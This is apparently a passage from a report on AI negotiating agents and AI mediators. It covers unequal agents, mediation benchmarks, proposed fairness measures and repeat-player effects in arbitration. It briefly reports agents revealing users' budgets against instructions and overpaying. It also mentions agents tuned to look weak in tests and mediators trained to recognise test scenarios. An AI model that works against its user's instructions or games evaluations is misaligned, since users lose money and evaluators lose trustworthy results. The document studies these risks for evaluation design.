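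Sellers with a weak agent received 9.5% less on average than sellers with a strong one, and those with GPT-3.5 received 14.13% less. Buyers with a weak agent paid about 2% more. These comparisons cover only 39 negotiations that every pairing completed. The average payment was about $1.4 million, so the percentages mostly reflect property negotiations and are a poor guide to how much someone would lose in a dispute over a deposit.

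The agents' mistakes may be more relevant. Qwen2.5-7B, the weakest of the nine by this measure, exceeded its user's budget in 11.76% of cases, and the problem was worse when the budget was small. When the budget was large, several models paid more than the list price. This often happened after the seller asked about the budget and the buyer's agent revealed it, despite instructions not to do so unless necessary. In mediation, a tenant's agent could similarly reveal that she would accept $1,100.

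Those models are now out of date, but newer ones still differ in how well they negotiate. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2% of negotiations, while the strongest never did. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) tested 18 models with simulated suppliers. The best model kept 81% of the bargaining range for its user, and the worst kept 60%.

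Liang and Xu only partly confirm that the stronger agent wins. When two models from the same company bargained, the stronger one usually took more of the gain. This pattern didn't hold between models from different companies. Alibaba's best Qwen model was highly capable but kept only 27% of the gain when selling to other companies' models. A gap in general ability therefore doesn't reliably show which party is at a disadvantage.

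A strong agent doesn't always hurt the other side, either. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded colored chips in groups of three, and each person valued the colors differently. When some players let an AI trade for them, players who acted for themselves gained 21.6% more, because the AI proposed better trades for everyone. This is encouraging for disputes with several issues, such as a divorce, but in a dispute over only $2,000, every dollar that one agent wins comes from the other party.

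### Losses that surveys and complaints miss

Suppose the landlord in the deposit dispute has the better agent, so the tenant gets only a fifth of the $500 gain from settling. She settles at $1,200 instead of $1,350.

She has lost $150, but she couldn't tell that from anything that happened to her. Nobody threatened her or lied to her, and she did better than she would have in court. She won't complain about a loss she doesn't know about, and if the operator asks whether she is satisfied, she will probably say yes. A lawyer who read the settlement would see a figure within the reasonable range.

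Complaints also work poorly against harm that comes from many small disadvantages, without any single clear wrong. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Inequality*, point out that unequal agents can cause this kind of harm. The law usually requires a particular wrong before it provides a remedy. If ten thousand tenants each lose $150, landlords gain $1.5 million, but there may be no single case that a court or regulator would take up.

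People's preferences are also a poor guide to which kind of AI help gets them better results. In the chip-trading experiment, 44% preferred an AI that suggested offers and left the decision to them, and 19% preferred one that traded for them. Yet groups gained significantly more in total only when they had access to the AI that traded for them. When people made the final decision, they often changed or ignored good suggestions, though they may have had sensible reasons to want control.

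The same problem affects ratings of preparation tools. In Bergen and Kraus's first test, students' trust in the mediator and confidence in the outcome rose by similar amounts whether they talked to the AI or to a professional, so the AI's greater flattery did not show up in these ratings. People can also be too pessimistic. *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (2026) describes a scenario in which a language model rated participants as achieving more of their goals, while the participants thought they had achieved less.

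Surveys are still useful for learning what only the party knows, such as whether she felt frightened, rushed or ignored. The operator needs another measure to tell whether she got a fair amount.

One option is to compare settlements across cases. If settlements in similar deposit disputes have a standard deviation of $300, an evaluator would need about 63 cases with a weak agent and 63 with a strong one to have an 80% chance of detecting an average gap of $150. Tenants with weaker agents may also have weaker evidence, so the comparison would have to account for that.

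A replay avoids that difficulty. With the parties' permission, or with invented disputes, the evaluator runs the same negotiation again with equally good agents on both sides, much as Anthropic ran several markets with the same people and goods. If the replays settle around $1,350 and the original settled at $1,200, the inequality between the original agents probably caused the lower settlement. The evaluator should run each version many times, because results can vary by chance from one run to the next.

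### Checking for a gap

An AI mediator could start by asking both parties whether an AI system is negotiating for them and which one. This would reveal an obvious mismatch, such as a company's specialized system facing a tenant with no help at all. But a model's name isn't enough to predict how well it will bargain. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the division of the gain depended far more on how patient each agent was instructed to be than on which of a company's models it used, so two parties with the same model could still be very unequal.

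The evidence on other instructions is mixed. In Project Deal, people who told their agents to bargain aggressively did not get significantly better prices. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) reports on a large competition between AI negotiators, in which agents whose instructions emphasized dominance claimed more for themselves in the deals they made.

A short practice negotiation would be more informative than a questionnaire. Before the mediation, each agent could bargain over an invented dispute in which the mediator's operator knows both parties' BATNAs. If the tenant's agent reveals her limit or accepts less than her BATNA, she needs better help. A company could tune its agent to look weak in the test, but it would gain little if the result only decides what help the tenant is offered.

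### Who should know about the gap

Telling the landlord that the tenant has a weak agent would make things worse for the tenant. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), people consistently proposed fair trades to each other, but the researchers warn that people may start to bargain more aggressively if they realize that an AI concedes easily.

Just revealing that a party has an AI agent can hurt that party. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), players earned less when others believed them to be AI, including when the label said the AI was acting for a human. The deals these players did make were not clearly worse for either side, so much of the loss may have come from being left out of deals. A tenant and landlord in mediation can't choose other partners, so the effect might be smaller there, but the landlord could still refuse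 to take offers from the tenant's AI seriously.

The AI mediator should therefore report the result of each test only to the party whose agent took it. It could also give both parties the same general warning before bargaining starts: "A weaker AI agent can get you worse terms without your noticing. You can use ours for free or talk to a human adviser." Without the offer of help, the warning would only worry the tenant. Telling both parties the same thing meets the mediator's duty to be impartial, though it will mostly help the party with the worse agent.

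Sharp and colleagues ask whether AI agents should have to meet a stricter standard than human experts. There are two good reasons to think so in mediation, even though human lawyers are unequal too and mediators don't warn people about that. First, a tenant without a lawyer knows it, but a tenant with a weak agent may think she is well represented. Second, an operator can give her a strong agent for a tiny fraction of what a lawyer would cost.

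### Correcting the gap

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two proposed remedies for unequal agents: a basic service for everyone, and credentials that would let agents deal only with others of similar ability. Credentials might work in a market with many buyers and sellers, but they don't work in a dispute, because a tenant with a claim against her landlord can't exchange him for one with a worse agent.

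A free basic agent is more promising, but giving both parties the same model does not make the bargaining equal. When Liang and Xu had models bargain against copies of themselves, the buyer got an average of 40% of the gain with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. An operator should test its agent in both roles and change the model or its instructions if the agent gets better results for landlords than for tenants. The tenant should also be free to use an agent from another developer, as with an AI adviser. Even a balanced agent can't give the tenant the knowledge that a repeat player has gained from hundreds of earlier cases.

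Liang and Xu recommend an automatic check that rejects contracts on which a party would lose money. In the deposit dispute, the check would compare each offer with the tenant's estimated BATNA and ask her to confirm personally before her agent accepted anything lower. It would flag a settlement of $950 but not one of $1,200, so it would limit serious mistakes but not make the division equal.

No agent should be able to commit its user to a deal on its own. Anthropic let agents close deals without human approval, but says people should not deploy them this way in practice. Zhu, Thain and colleagues suggest a veto window, in which the user can block what the agent has agreed to. Like a cooling-off period, this lets the tenant stop a deal she dislikes but doesn't protect her from one whose drawbacks she can't see.

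The AI mediator also should not try to correct the gap by quietly favoring the tenant. It would be guessing how much she had lost, the landlord never agreed to the favoritism, and his agent could offset it by making lower offers.

A better correction is to make the agents' skill matter less. If the mediator bases its suggested amounts only on shared evidence and the law, which already helps to prevent leaks, the tenant's agent doesn't have to argue brilliantly to get her a reasonable offer. This works only if the more persuasive agent doesn't sway the mediator. An evaluator can check this by giving the mediator the same evidence twice, with the strong agent arguing for the landlord the first time and for the tenant the second. The suggested range should stay about the same.

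## Simulated disputes: what benchmarks measure and how to test for fairness

Checking whether an AI mediator favors the side with the better agent takes hundreds of negotiations, which is affordable only if language models play the parties. Researchers have built benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, that compare AI mediators with simulated parties. Their main scores measure how close the parties come to agreement, and none of the scores shows whether the weaker party would have done better to refuse the agreement.

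### How SoCRATES works

In *SoCRATES*, Yun, Park and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models as mediators in disputes based on real ones. An AI research tool searched the web for public conflicts in eight fields, from sales to international relations. GPT-5.4 then rewrote each conflict with invented names, up to four topics and a few options for each. In one example, the closure of a New York hospital became a negotiation between a hospital network and a state regulator over emergency care, investment in nearby hospitals, protection for staff and accountability for earlier cuts.

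Another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, plays the parties. Each party has a private objective, a fallback if the talks fail, a starting position on each topic, and 100 points divided among the topics by importance. The mediator sees none of this, unlike the AI mediator in Hale and Gratch's experiment with human disputants. It reads the shared background and the conversation, and at every turn it decides whether to speak.

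The talks end when every party signals agreement, when one walks away, or after 100 turns. Yun and colleagues ran each scenario three times without a mediator and kept it only if all three runs ended in impasse. This gave them 40 scenarios, five from each field. They then ran every scenario in 15 conditions:

- the original version
- three versions in which the parties compete, avoid conflict or accommodate each other
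- one with a third party
- one with a background five times as long
- three combinations of calm and volatile parties
- six pairings of American, Chinese and Korean cultural profiles

Each mediator therefore handled 600 disputes, and Yun and colleagues compared each one with a matching run that had no mediator. DeepSeek-V3.2 also acted as the judge. It rated the parties' agreement on each topic from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and averaged them. If S is the final score, then

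consensus gain = (S with mediator − S without) / (1 − S without) × 100

A gain of 100 means the mediator closed all the remaining disagreement, and a negative gain means the parties ended further apart than they would have without mediation.

GPT-5.4-mini had the highest average gain, 34.4, meaning it closed about a third of the disagreement, and the lowest average was 15.7. Sales disputes were the easiest, with an average gain of 41.3 across all eight mediators, compared with 19.0 for legal disputes. The two commercial models were small, cheap versions, so larger or newer ones may do better.

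Depending on the mediator, gains fell by 18.9 to 64.1 points when the parties were competitive and by 13.8 to 66.8 points when they were accommodating. The second result is surprising because accommodating people should be easy to bring to an agreement. The formula may explain part of it. If accommodating parties reach 0.9 on their own and 0.8 with a mediator, the gain is −100. An equal fall from 0.4 to 0.3 gives a gain of only about −17.

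### A mediator that rightly stops scores zero

Suppose a frightened tenant and her landlord reach a score of 0.4 without a mediator. One mediator presses her until she accepts all of the landlord's terms. The final score is 1, so the gain is (1 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4) × 100, or 100. A second mediator notices her fear and ends the mediation with the score still at 0.4, so its gain is 0. If it had ended the mediation earlier, when the score was 0.2, its gain would have been −33.

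A few such cases can change a ranking. Suppose 4 of the 40 disputes involve a frightened party, every dispute reaches 0.4 without a mediator, and both mediators close half of the gap in the other 36. The mediator that presses the frightened parties averages 55, and the one that stops averages 45. That 10-point difference is much larger than the 3.7 points separating the top four mediators in SoCRATES.

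A SoCRATES mediator can only speak or stay silent, so it can't stop a dispute. It also can't ask the tenant about threats in private, because everything it says appears in the joint conversation. Its instructions are to step in when the parties are stuck, confused or increasingly upset, or when one of them asks a question it can help with, and to stay out when the conversation is flowing well. It may therefore stay silent while the tenant quietly gives up, because that conversation can also flow well.

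The choice of scenarios is also a problem. If a weaker party gives in without a mediator, the dispute counts as resolved and never enters the benchmark. Some of the disputes that do enter should perhaps end in impasse, because three failed negotiations don't show that any deal would have left both sides better off than their fallbacks.

The score also doesn't depend on which option the parties choose. In the hospital dispute, at least 85% of the affected staff would get new jobs under one option, while under another they would get only the legal minimum severance. Full agreement on either gets the same score. The staff unions were parties to the real conflict but are left out of the two-party version.

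Yun and colleagues acknowledge that good mediation also involves procedural fairness, satisfaction, trust and emotional repair, but leave these for future work because they depend on the parties' perceptions and are harder to validate. This is true of trust, but whether a settlement is worth less than a party's BATNA doesn't depend on perceptions. The scenarios already describe each party's fallback, so a developer could begin by putting a value on it.

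### ProMediate and AgentMediation

*ProMediate* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) uses six multi-party negotiation exercises from Harvard's Program on Negotiation. Its main score, consensus change, is the average agreement over the last ten turns minus the average over the first ten. A language model judges agreement partly by whether the parties sound cooperative and open to compromise. A frightened party who tries to sound agreeable would therefore raise the score before conceding anything.

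A mediator with detailed instructions on social intelligence helped most when the parties were competitive. In those disputes, consensus rose by 10.65 percentage points with this mediator, 7.01 with a simpler one and 6.83 with none. When the parties avoided contentious topics, however, consensus rose more without a mediator (17.49 points) than with the socially intelligent one (13.25 points).

Liu and colleagues also had a model rate how well each intervention dealt with misunderstandings, emotions, faulty reasoning and poor communication. These ratings barely correlated with whether agreement then rose faster (0.01), and agreement often fell after a highly rated intervention. Liu and colleagues suggest that a good mediator sometimes has to bring hidden disagreements into the open, which they call "constructive friction". Reality-testing can also lower agreement. A tenant who learns that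 her case is strong may reject an offer she was about to accept, so consensus falls because the mediator helped her.

*Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes AgentMediation, a system built from 330 real civil disputes in a database of China's Supreme People's Court. The researchers ran more than 14,000 simulated mediations and scored them on several measures, which show more than agreement alone could. When every party was accommodating, everyone accepted the solution in 97% of disputes, compared with 82% when the parties had no assigned style. Yet average satisfaction was slightly lower, at 53.35 out of 100 compared with 54.77. The researchers call this "surface-level consensus", in which people agree outwardly but remain dissatisfied.

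| | SoCRATES | ProMediate | AgentMediation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes | 40 scenarios based on public conflicts | Six training exercises with several parties | 330 Chinese civil disputes |
| Main score | Share of the remaining disagreement that the mediator closes | Rise in agreement during the talks | Share of disputes in which every party accepts |
| Other scores | Timing and effect of interventions | Timing, effect and quality of interventions | Satisfaction, consensus, risk of a lawsuit, use of the law |
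| If the weaker party gives in completely | Score rises | Score rises | Success rises, but satisfaction may fall |

AgentMediation also treats a lower risk of a lawsuit as a better result. The risk was lowest, at 16.75 out of 100, when every party was accommodating. But suing may be a tenant's best alternative to settling, and a mediator that talks her out of a strong claim would improve this score.

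Satisfaction is a weak safeguard because even people with legal training find it hard to judge from a transcript. When three legal experts rated the same 50 cases, their agreement was only 0.344 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In another check, legal experts wrote full mediations for 20 real disputes, and experts compared these with simulated ones on 18 points. On most points they usually saw no difference. They preferred the human version most often on awareness of fairness, choosing it in five disputes and the simulation in two.

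### Whether a simulated weak party behaves like one

A developer could add a frightened tenant to any of these benchmarks by describing her as frightened in the instructions to the model that plays her. The model may then write frightened messages but bargain as it always does.

Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, had four small OpenAI models each negotiate a house sale with a copy of itself. The seller would accept no less than $225,000, and the buyer could pay no more than $235,000. Shah and colleagues then varied the strength of each side's bargaining position. A strong buyer was an investor with other houses to choose from, while a weak one had young children, a wife who wanted to move immediately and no other house in view. A strong seller had a popular property and no hurry, and a weak one had to sell in a recession.

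Strong sellers should get a higher price than weak ones, and strong buyers should pay less than weak ones. The table gives median prices, in thousands of dollars, from the version in which the models also received details of the house and its neighborhood.

| Model | Strong seller | Weak seller | Strong buyer | Weak buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 232.5 | 232.5 | 230.0 | 233.8 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 235.0 | 235.0 | 235.0 | 235.0 |
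| GPT-4o-mini | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 |
| o4-mini | 226.3 | 235.0 | 235.0 | 233.8 |

Only GPT-4.1-mini's buyers did clearly better when they were strong. With o4-mini, the seller got $8,700 more when weak. The models also tended to concede faster when they were strong, although GPT-4.1-nano held out more firmly when strong in this version.

The story's lack of effect on the models was not necessarily a flaw, because their price limits stayed the same. In the bargaining model, a seller who will refuse anything under $225,000 has the same BATNA whether or not there is a recession. Shah and colleagues' human data came from the basic version of the sale, in which people settled at the midpoint of $230,000, so the data can't show how much the stories about weakness would have affected people. The models are also old and small, but the result is a good reason to check a simulated party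 before relying on it.

Personality labels have similar problems. *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) compared three models with people in 248 disputes over a basketball jersey. More agreeable versions of all three models got worse results, but no personality trait predicted how well people did. People who scored high on neuroticism, which includes a tendency to worry, were less likely to accept an offer, but none of the models reproduced this. An evaluator who simulated a weak tenant by labelling her "very agreeable" would therefore be testing model behavior that real tenants may not share.

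A simulated strong party can also be too weak. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told some agents what the other side valued. The agents understood this information but did not reliably use it to get better deals. An AI mediator tested with a simulated landlord like this might look safe only because the landlord failed to use its advantage.

Models respond to power when the instructions state it as a number, just as they responded to patience in Liang and Xu's negotiations. An evaluator should therefore give each party a BATNA in dollars, a cost for each week of delay and a belief about its chances in court.

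It may be even better if the model playing the weaker party doesn't decide what to accept. A simple program could apply a rule, such as lowering the tenant's demand by $50 each time the landlord refuses, and the model would only write her messages. The program could also make her reveal a threat only when the mediator asks about threats in private. This makes her behavior predictable, but the rules are still the evaluator's guess about how weaker parties act.

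Before testing any mediator, the evaluator should make the same series of offers to the weak and strong versions of the tenant. If the weak version doesn't accept clearly lower offers than the strong version does, the simulated difference in power has no effect for a mediator to reduce.

### Matched disputes

A fairness test needs sets of disputes that are identical except for the balance of power between the parties, and the deposit dispute can supply one set. In the basic version, the tenant's BATNA is worth $1,100 and the landlord would pay up to $1,600, so splitting the $500 difference equally gives the tenant $1,350.

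| Version | What changes | Right result |
|---|---|---|
| Equal parties | Nothing | Settlement near $1,350 |
| Pessimistic tenant | She thinks her chance in court is 30% instead of 70% | Still near $1,350 |
| Poorer tenant | Waiting for court costs her $200, so her BATNA is $900 | Settlement near $1,250 |
| Threatened tenant | The landlord has threatened her by phone | Pause and referral to a human |
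| Nervous tenant | The landlord is rude and she is anxious, but nobody has made a threat | Settlement near $1,350 |
| No possible deal | The landlord wants a court ruling, worth $600 to him, so he would pay only $1,000 | Impasse |

The poorer tenant should still get half the gain. If the pessimistic tenant settles for less, the mediator has failed to correct her mistake.

The nervous tenant case tests whether a mediator stops whenever it detects distress. Settling should be the right outcome in most of the test disputes. Otherwise, a mediator that stopped every case would score well.

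The evaluator then swaps which party is stronger. In the swapped version, the landlord rents out a single flat and has never had a dispute, while the tenant is an experienced property lawyer. The evidence and both BATNAs stay the same. Without the swap, a low result for the tenant could mean either that the mediator favors strong parties or that it favors landlords.

The models playing the parties should also swap roles, because a model may do better in one role for reasons unrelated to power. In Kwon and colleagues' disputes, GPT-4o mini scored about 34 points higher as a seller than as a buyer after controlling for personality, while human sellers scored about 6 points lower than human buyers.

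Each side should also make the first offer in half of the runs, because Cosentino and colleagues found that final agreements depended heavily on the opening offers. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, buys a camera. The model paid an average of $444.60 when the seller opened at $550, $432.10 when the seller opened at $520, and $422.60 when it made the first offer itself.

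All of these disputes are single cases. A company that learns from hundreds of them needs a separate test.

### Five measures

Let x be what the landlord pays, T the tenant's true BATNA, and L the most the landlord would pay to avoid court. In the formulas, the tenant is the weaker party.

1. **Weaker party's share of the gain** = (x − T) / (L − T). A settlement of $1,350 gives her 50%, $1,200 gives her 20%, and $950 gives her −30%.
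2. **Rate of settlements below BATNA** = settlements worth less to the weaker party than her BATNA / all settlements.
3. **Outcome gap after a swap** = the tenant's share when she is the stronger party − her share when she is the weaker party.
4. **Correct termination rate** = disputes that the mediator rightly stopped / all disputes that it should have stopped.
5. **False termination rate** = disputes that the mediator wrongly stopped / all disputes that it should have let continue.

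Oh and colleagues use a similar formula for a buyer's share, but they limit the result to between 0 and 1. A fairness test has to keep the negative values, because they show how much a party lost by settling. The test can use Nash's equal split of 50% as a reference point, although nobody is legally entitled to it.

A threat can make a bad settlement look good. If the landlord's threat lowers the tenant's BATNA from $1,100 to $600, a settlement of $1,000 seems to give her 40% of the gain. Measured from her original BATNA of $1,100, her share is −20%. The evaluator should always calculate T, the tenant's BATNA, as if the landlord had not made the threat.

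The share of the gain is measured only in disputes that settle, so a mediator could raise its average by letting the difficult ones fail. The evaluator should report a second average that counts each impasse as a gain of zero, but should not expect every good deal to happen. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) cites a 1983 proof by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite that, when buyers and sellers keep their limits private, no voluntary procedure can capture every possible gain without outside money.

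For the two termination rates, a pause with a referral to a human counts as stopping only if the software also blocks further offers. The evaluator should record how many messages the mediator sent between being told of the threat and stopping, because stopping after the tenant has agreed to $950 is too late.

Most of these measures come from dollar amounts the evaluator set in advance, so they don't need a language model as a judge. The measures should stay separate, because a combined score would let a mediator make up for ignoring threats by getting slightly better prices for everyone else.

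### An invented set of results

Suppose an evaluator tests three mediators on 200 disputes. In 150 of them, nobody has made a threat and a fair settlement is possible. In the other 50, the stronger party has made a serious threat and the mediator should stop. The evaluator then repeats the 150 disputes with the power relation swapped. The figures below are invented, and the consensus gains assume that consensus ended at 0.4 in each matching run without a mediator.

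| Invented results | Mediator A: always pushes for a deal | Mediator B: has safeguards | Mediator C: always stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus gain | 85 | 55 | 0 |
| Settlements where settling was right | 120 of 150 (80%) | 105 of 150 (70%) | 0 of 150 |
| Weaker party's share, without threats | 25% | 46% | No settlements |
| Settlements below BATNA | 51 of 170 (30%) | 4 of 110 (4%) | No settlements |
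| Outcome gap after the swap | 45 points | 7 points | No settlements |
| Correct terminations | 0 of 50 | 45 of 50 (90%) | 50 of 50 (100%) |
| False terminations | 0 of 150 | 9 of 150 (6%) | 150 of 150 (100%) |

A scores far higher than B on consensus gain, partly because A settled all 50 of the disputes that it should have stopped. With A, the tenant in the deposit dispute gets an average of $1,225 when she is the weaker party and $1,450 when she is the stronger one, a difference of $225, compared with $35 with B.

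C never misses a threat, but it helps nobody settle. Subtracting the false termination rate from the correct termination rate gives 84 points for B and zero for both A and C, since neither can tell the two kinds of dispute apart.

Because of its safeguards, B settles 15 fewer of the disputes that should have been settled. This seems acceptable, since a party whose case B wrongly pauses can talk to a human and continue. B also misses five threats, which is too many for disputes that involve physical danger. With only 50 such cases, its true rate of correct terminations could plausibly be from about 79% to 96%. To narrow this range, the evaluator needs more scenarios with different threats, because running the same scenario 50 times mostly shows how the mediator handles that scenario.

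If a fourth mediator gave the tenant 30% when she was weaker and 34% when she was stronger, the gap would be only 4 points. But she would do badly in both versions, so the mediator would be favoring landlords regardless of which side had more power. The evaluator therefore has to check both shares as well as the gap.

### Checking the test with human experts

The results are only as reliable as the decisions about which disputes a mediator should stop. Experienced mediators, lawyers and people who have lived through coercion should decide this before they see how any AI mediator performed. Each expert would read a full scenario, including the hidden facts, and mark it "stop", "continue" or "unclear". The lawyers would also estimate both parties' BATNAs. If the experts disagree about a scenario, the evaluator should leave it out of the two termination rates and report separately how the AI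 mediators handled it.

The choice of experts matters. Yun and colleagues checked their AI judge against the ratings of two graduate students, supervised by a researcher trained in negotiation and diplomacy. They call the students experts, but neither was a professional negotiator. The judge's scores correlated well with the students' ratings (0.82), while the scores of workers recruited online did not (0.33). Judging whether a tenant is afraid is probably harder than judging whether two parties agree, so online workers are unlikely to be good enough.

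Next, the experts should read a sample of transcripts without knowing which mediator produced them or what the parties were hiding. They would mark where a competent human would have asked a question in private or stopped the mediation. This distinguishes a mediator that makes the mistake of never asking about threats from one that asks properly, gets a false denial, and may have done all it could.

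People should also play the parties in some of the disputes, with the same private facts and real money at stake, including a payment if they walk away. Suppose the weaker party's share falls by 20 points when people play the roles but by only 3 when models do. The simulation then understates the weaker party's disadvantage, and a mediator's good results in it are weak evidence of fairness. Such checks could also compare language, anger and strategies, as *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* (2025) does for models and people in the same dispute.

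The evaluator should keep some scenarios secret, because a developer who has seen them all could train a mediator to recognize the threatened tenant by her wording. After each update to the mediator's model, the evaluator should rerun the test with the same facts in new wording.

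## Case records: how repeat players gain, and how they could exploit an AI mediator

An AI mediator that treats both parties fairly in every test dispute could still become less fair in use. A company that brings it a thousand disputes can learn from each one, while nearly every customer is using it for the first time. The closest long-run evidence comes from studies of who wins in arbitration, where companies have faced employees and customers for decades.

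### Why repeat players come out ahead

Marc Galanter's 1974 paper *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* divides the people and organizations that use the law into one-shotters and repeat players, and argues that repeat players have advantages even when nobody is biased in their favor. A large landlord can write the lease and keep records with the next dispute in mind. It can employ specialists, spread their cost over many cases, and get to know the people who run the process. It can also accept a bad loss in one case if its total over a hundred cases improves, which a tenant with only one deposit at stake can't do.

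Repeat players can also try to change the rules. Epp, in *The Two Motifs of "Why the 'Haves' Come Out Ahead"*, emphasizes this capacity to "play for rules" over the long term. An insurer, for example, might settle a case that could set a bad precedent and fight one that could set a good precedent.

Galanter called the essay's claims speculative and tentative. They cover settlements as well as trials, because he counted a threat to go to court as litigation.

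### Employment arbitration

Lisa Blomgren Amsler, who then published as Lisa Bingham, tested the theory in *Employment Arbitration* (1997) using 270 commercial and employment awards from 1993 and 1994. She counted an employer as a repeat player if it appeared more than once. Repeat players won significantly more often than one-shot employers. Employees who won against repeat players recovered 11% of what they had claimed, compared with 48% against one-shot employers.

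California requires arbitration providers to publish basic facts about their consumer and employment cases, which made a larger study possible. Colvin's *An Empirical Study of Employment Arbitration* used these filings to analyze 3,945 cases that the American Arbitration Association handled nationwide and closed between 2003 and 2007. All arose under procedures that the employer had written. Arbitrators decided 1,213 cases, and the parties settled or dropped the rest.

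| Cases that an arbitrator decided | Employee won | Average award, counting losses as zero |
|---|---|---|
| Employer with one case in the data | 31.6% | $40,546 |
| Employer with several cases | 16.9% | $16,134 |
| Employer with several cases, each arbitrator heard one | 18.6% | $19,146 |
| Employer with several cases, same arbitrator heard more than one | 12.0% | $7,451 |

Most of the difference between the top two rows comes from employees losing more often. Those who won got an average of about $128,000 from one-shot employers and $95,000 from repeat players.

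Colvin lists several innocent explanations. Large employers may have better lawyers or know the process better. They may also treat their workers more fairly, or resolve strong claims through internal grievance procedures before arbitration. Employees would then lose more often because the claims that reached an arbitrator were weaker.

The bottom two rows help to test these explanations, because every employer in them is a repeat player. Employees still won less often when the arbitrator had more than one case with the same employer (p < 0.05), but the difference in awards was not statistically significant. Colvin suggests that arbitrators may favor an employer in the hope of more work, or that employers may learn which arbitrators tend to rule for them. In 97% of the cases, the employer paid all the arbitration fees beyond a small filing charge.

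This is suggestive, but it doesn't rule out innocent explanations. An employer with fifty cases is much more likely to meet the same arbitrator twice than an employer with two, so the bottom row probably contains the largest employers, with the best lawyers and grievance procedures. The filings also don't include the legal basis of each claim. Colvin points out that experienced lawyers for employees sometimes agree to reuse an arbitrator whom both sides trust, which could instead make the effect look smaller than it is.

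Earlier evidence on bias was mixed. *Is There a Bias in Arbitration of Nonunion Employment Disputes* (Bingham, 1995) found that employees recovered a larger share of their claims than employers did of theirs, which tends to contradict the theory that arbitrators favor whoever can pay them. In an abstract that Public Citizen reproduces, Andrea Chandrasekher and David Horton say that repeat players win more often even after researchers control for other factors. They add that earlier studies had not investigated whether the advantage comes from experience in arbitration or from the companies themselves.

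### How brokers choose arbitrators

Egan, Matvos and Seru (2025), in *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers*, come closer to isolating one cause. They studied 4,699 disputes between American investors and their financial advisers from 1998 to 2019, in arbitrations run by the industry's regulator, FINRA. For each case, FINRA draws a random list of potential arbitrators. Each side strikes some names and ranks the rest, and the arbitrator with the best combined ranking gets the case.

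Egan and colleagues first estimated how generous each arbitrator was, after adjusting for the allegations, the type of investment, the adviser's record, and the time and place. An arbitrator who was one standard deviation friendlier to the industry awarded 14 percentage points less of the amount claimed, or $33,600 less on the median claim of $240,000.

In 536 cases for which the researchers had the full lists, arbitrators who gave below-average awards were about 50% more likely to be chosen than those who gave above-average ones. If both sides had known how the arbitrators tended to rule, they would have struck each other's favorites and neither would have gained. Weaker claims are not a good explanation, because the lists were random and the comparison was between names on the same list. In 2007, FINRA limited the number of names each side could strike, and the advantage then shrank by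 more than half.

The investors seem to have lacked knowledge. Those with a lawyer from a specialist investors' bar ended up with arbitrators who typically awarded about 8 percentage points more than the arbitrators of people who represented themselves. There was only modest evidence that more experienced firms chose arbitrators better than less experienced ones.

Arbitrators earn a fee only when the parties choose them, so they also have a reason to change their behavior. If firms strike generous arbitrators and investors don't know whom to strike, each arbitrator gains by being slightly friendlier to firms than the others. Egan and colleagues modeled this competition and estimated that choosing arbitrators without input from either side would raise the average award by $60,000. About 60% of that increase would come from removing firms' advantage in using strikes, and 40% from reversing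 the whole pool's shift toward firms, which even a well-informed investor can't avoid. These estimates depend on the model's assumptions, unlike the findings about who got chosen.

### What carries over to mediation

A mediator can't impose a result, so a customer can refuse a proposal she dislikes. This removes the most direct way a biased arbitrator can hurt her. There is also less evidence about mediation than about arbitration. Colvin's study left out the 1,647 employment mediations in the filings it used.

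The repeat player's advantage still reaches mediation through the weaker party's BATNA. Suppose an employee will have to arbitrate if she doesn't settle. The average award in Colvin's data is $24,412 lower against a repeat player. If the employer's experience caused all of that difference, her expected award and the employer's expected loss would both fall by $24,412, and so would the midpoint between them. The true effect is probably smaller, because some of the difference must come from weaker claims. But even a perfectly neutral mediator would pass on whatever effect there is to the settlement.

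The competition for work carries over more directly to AI mediation. A company that can choose among mediation services and pays the one it chooses has the same influence over their operators that brokerage firms have over arbitrators. An operator could come to favor companies unintentionally by keeping whichever version of its mediator gets more contract renewals.

### Heckman v. Live Nation

In *Heckman v. Live Nation Entertainment, Inc.* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard a case in which a company had helped shape the forum for claims against it. Ticket buyers had accused Live Nation and its subsidiary Ticketmaster of monopolistic conduct. Ticketmaster's terms sent such claims to New Era, an arbitration company founded in 2020 that described its purpose as protecting clients against the risk of mass arbitration.

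Live Nation became New Era's first subscriber on June 21, 2021, and New Era published its procedures for mass claims later that day. Within two weeks, Ticketmaster changed its terms to require those procedures, even for tickets people had already bought.

Under the rules, New Era grouped similar claims, and a single arbitrator decided three test cases. Those decisions then governed the common questions in every other case in the group, including cases that customers filed later. The test cases were confidential. Live Nation had all the records because it took part in every test case, but the rules gave other customers no access to them, and New Era deleted the records 60 days after the cases ended. A customer who wanted to show that her case was different therefore had to distinguish it from cases she couldn't read about. She also had no right to demand documents from Live Nation.

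The court held the agreement unconscionable under California law, meaning roughly that it was too one-sided to enforce. The Supreme Court left that decision in place in October 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Live Nation Rejected by Supreme Court in Consumer Antitrust Case* (2025). In December, the trial judge allowed the ticket buyers to sue as a class, as Bloomberg Law's *Consumers Gain Class Certification in Suit Against Live Nation* (2025) reports.

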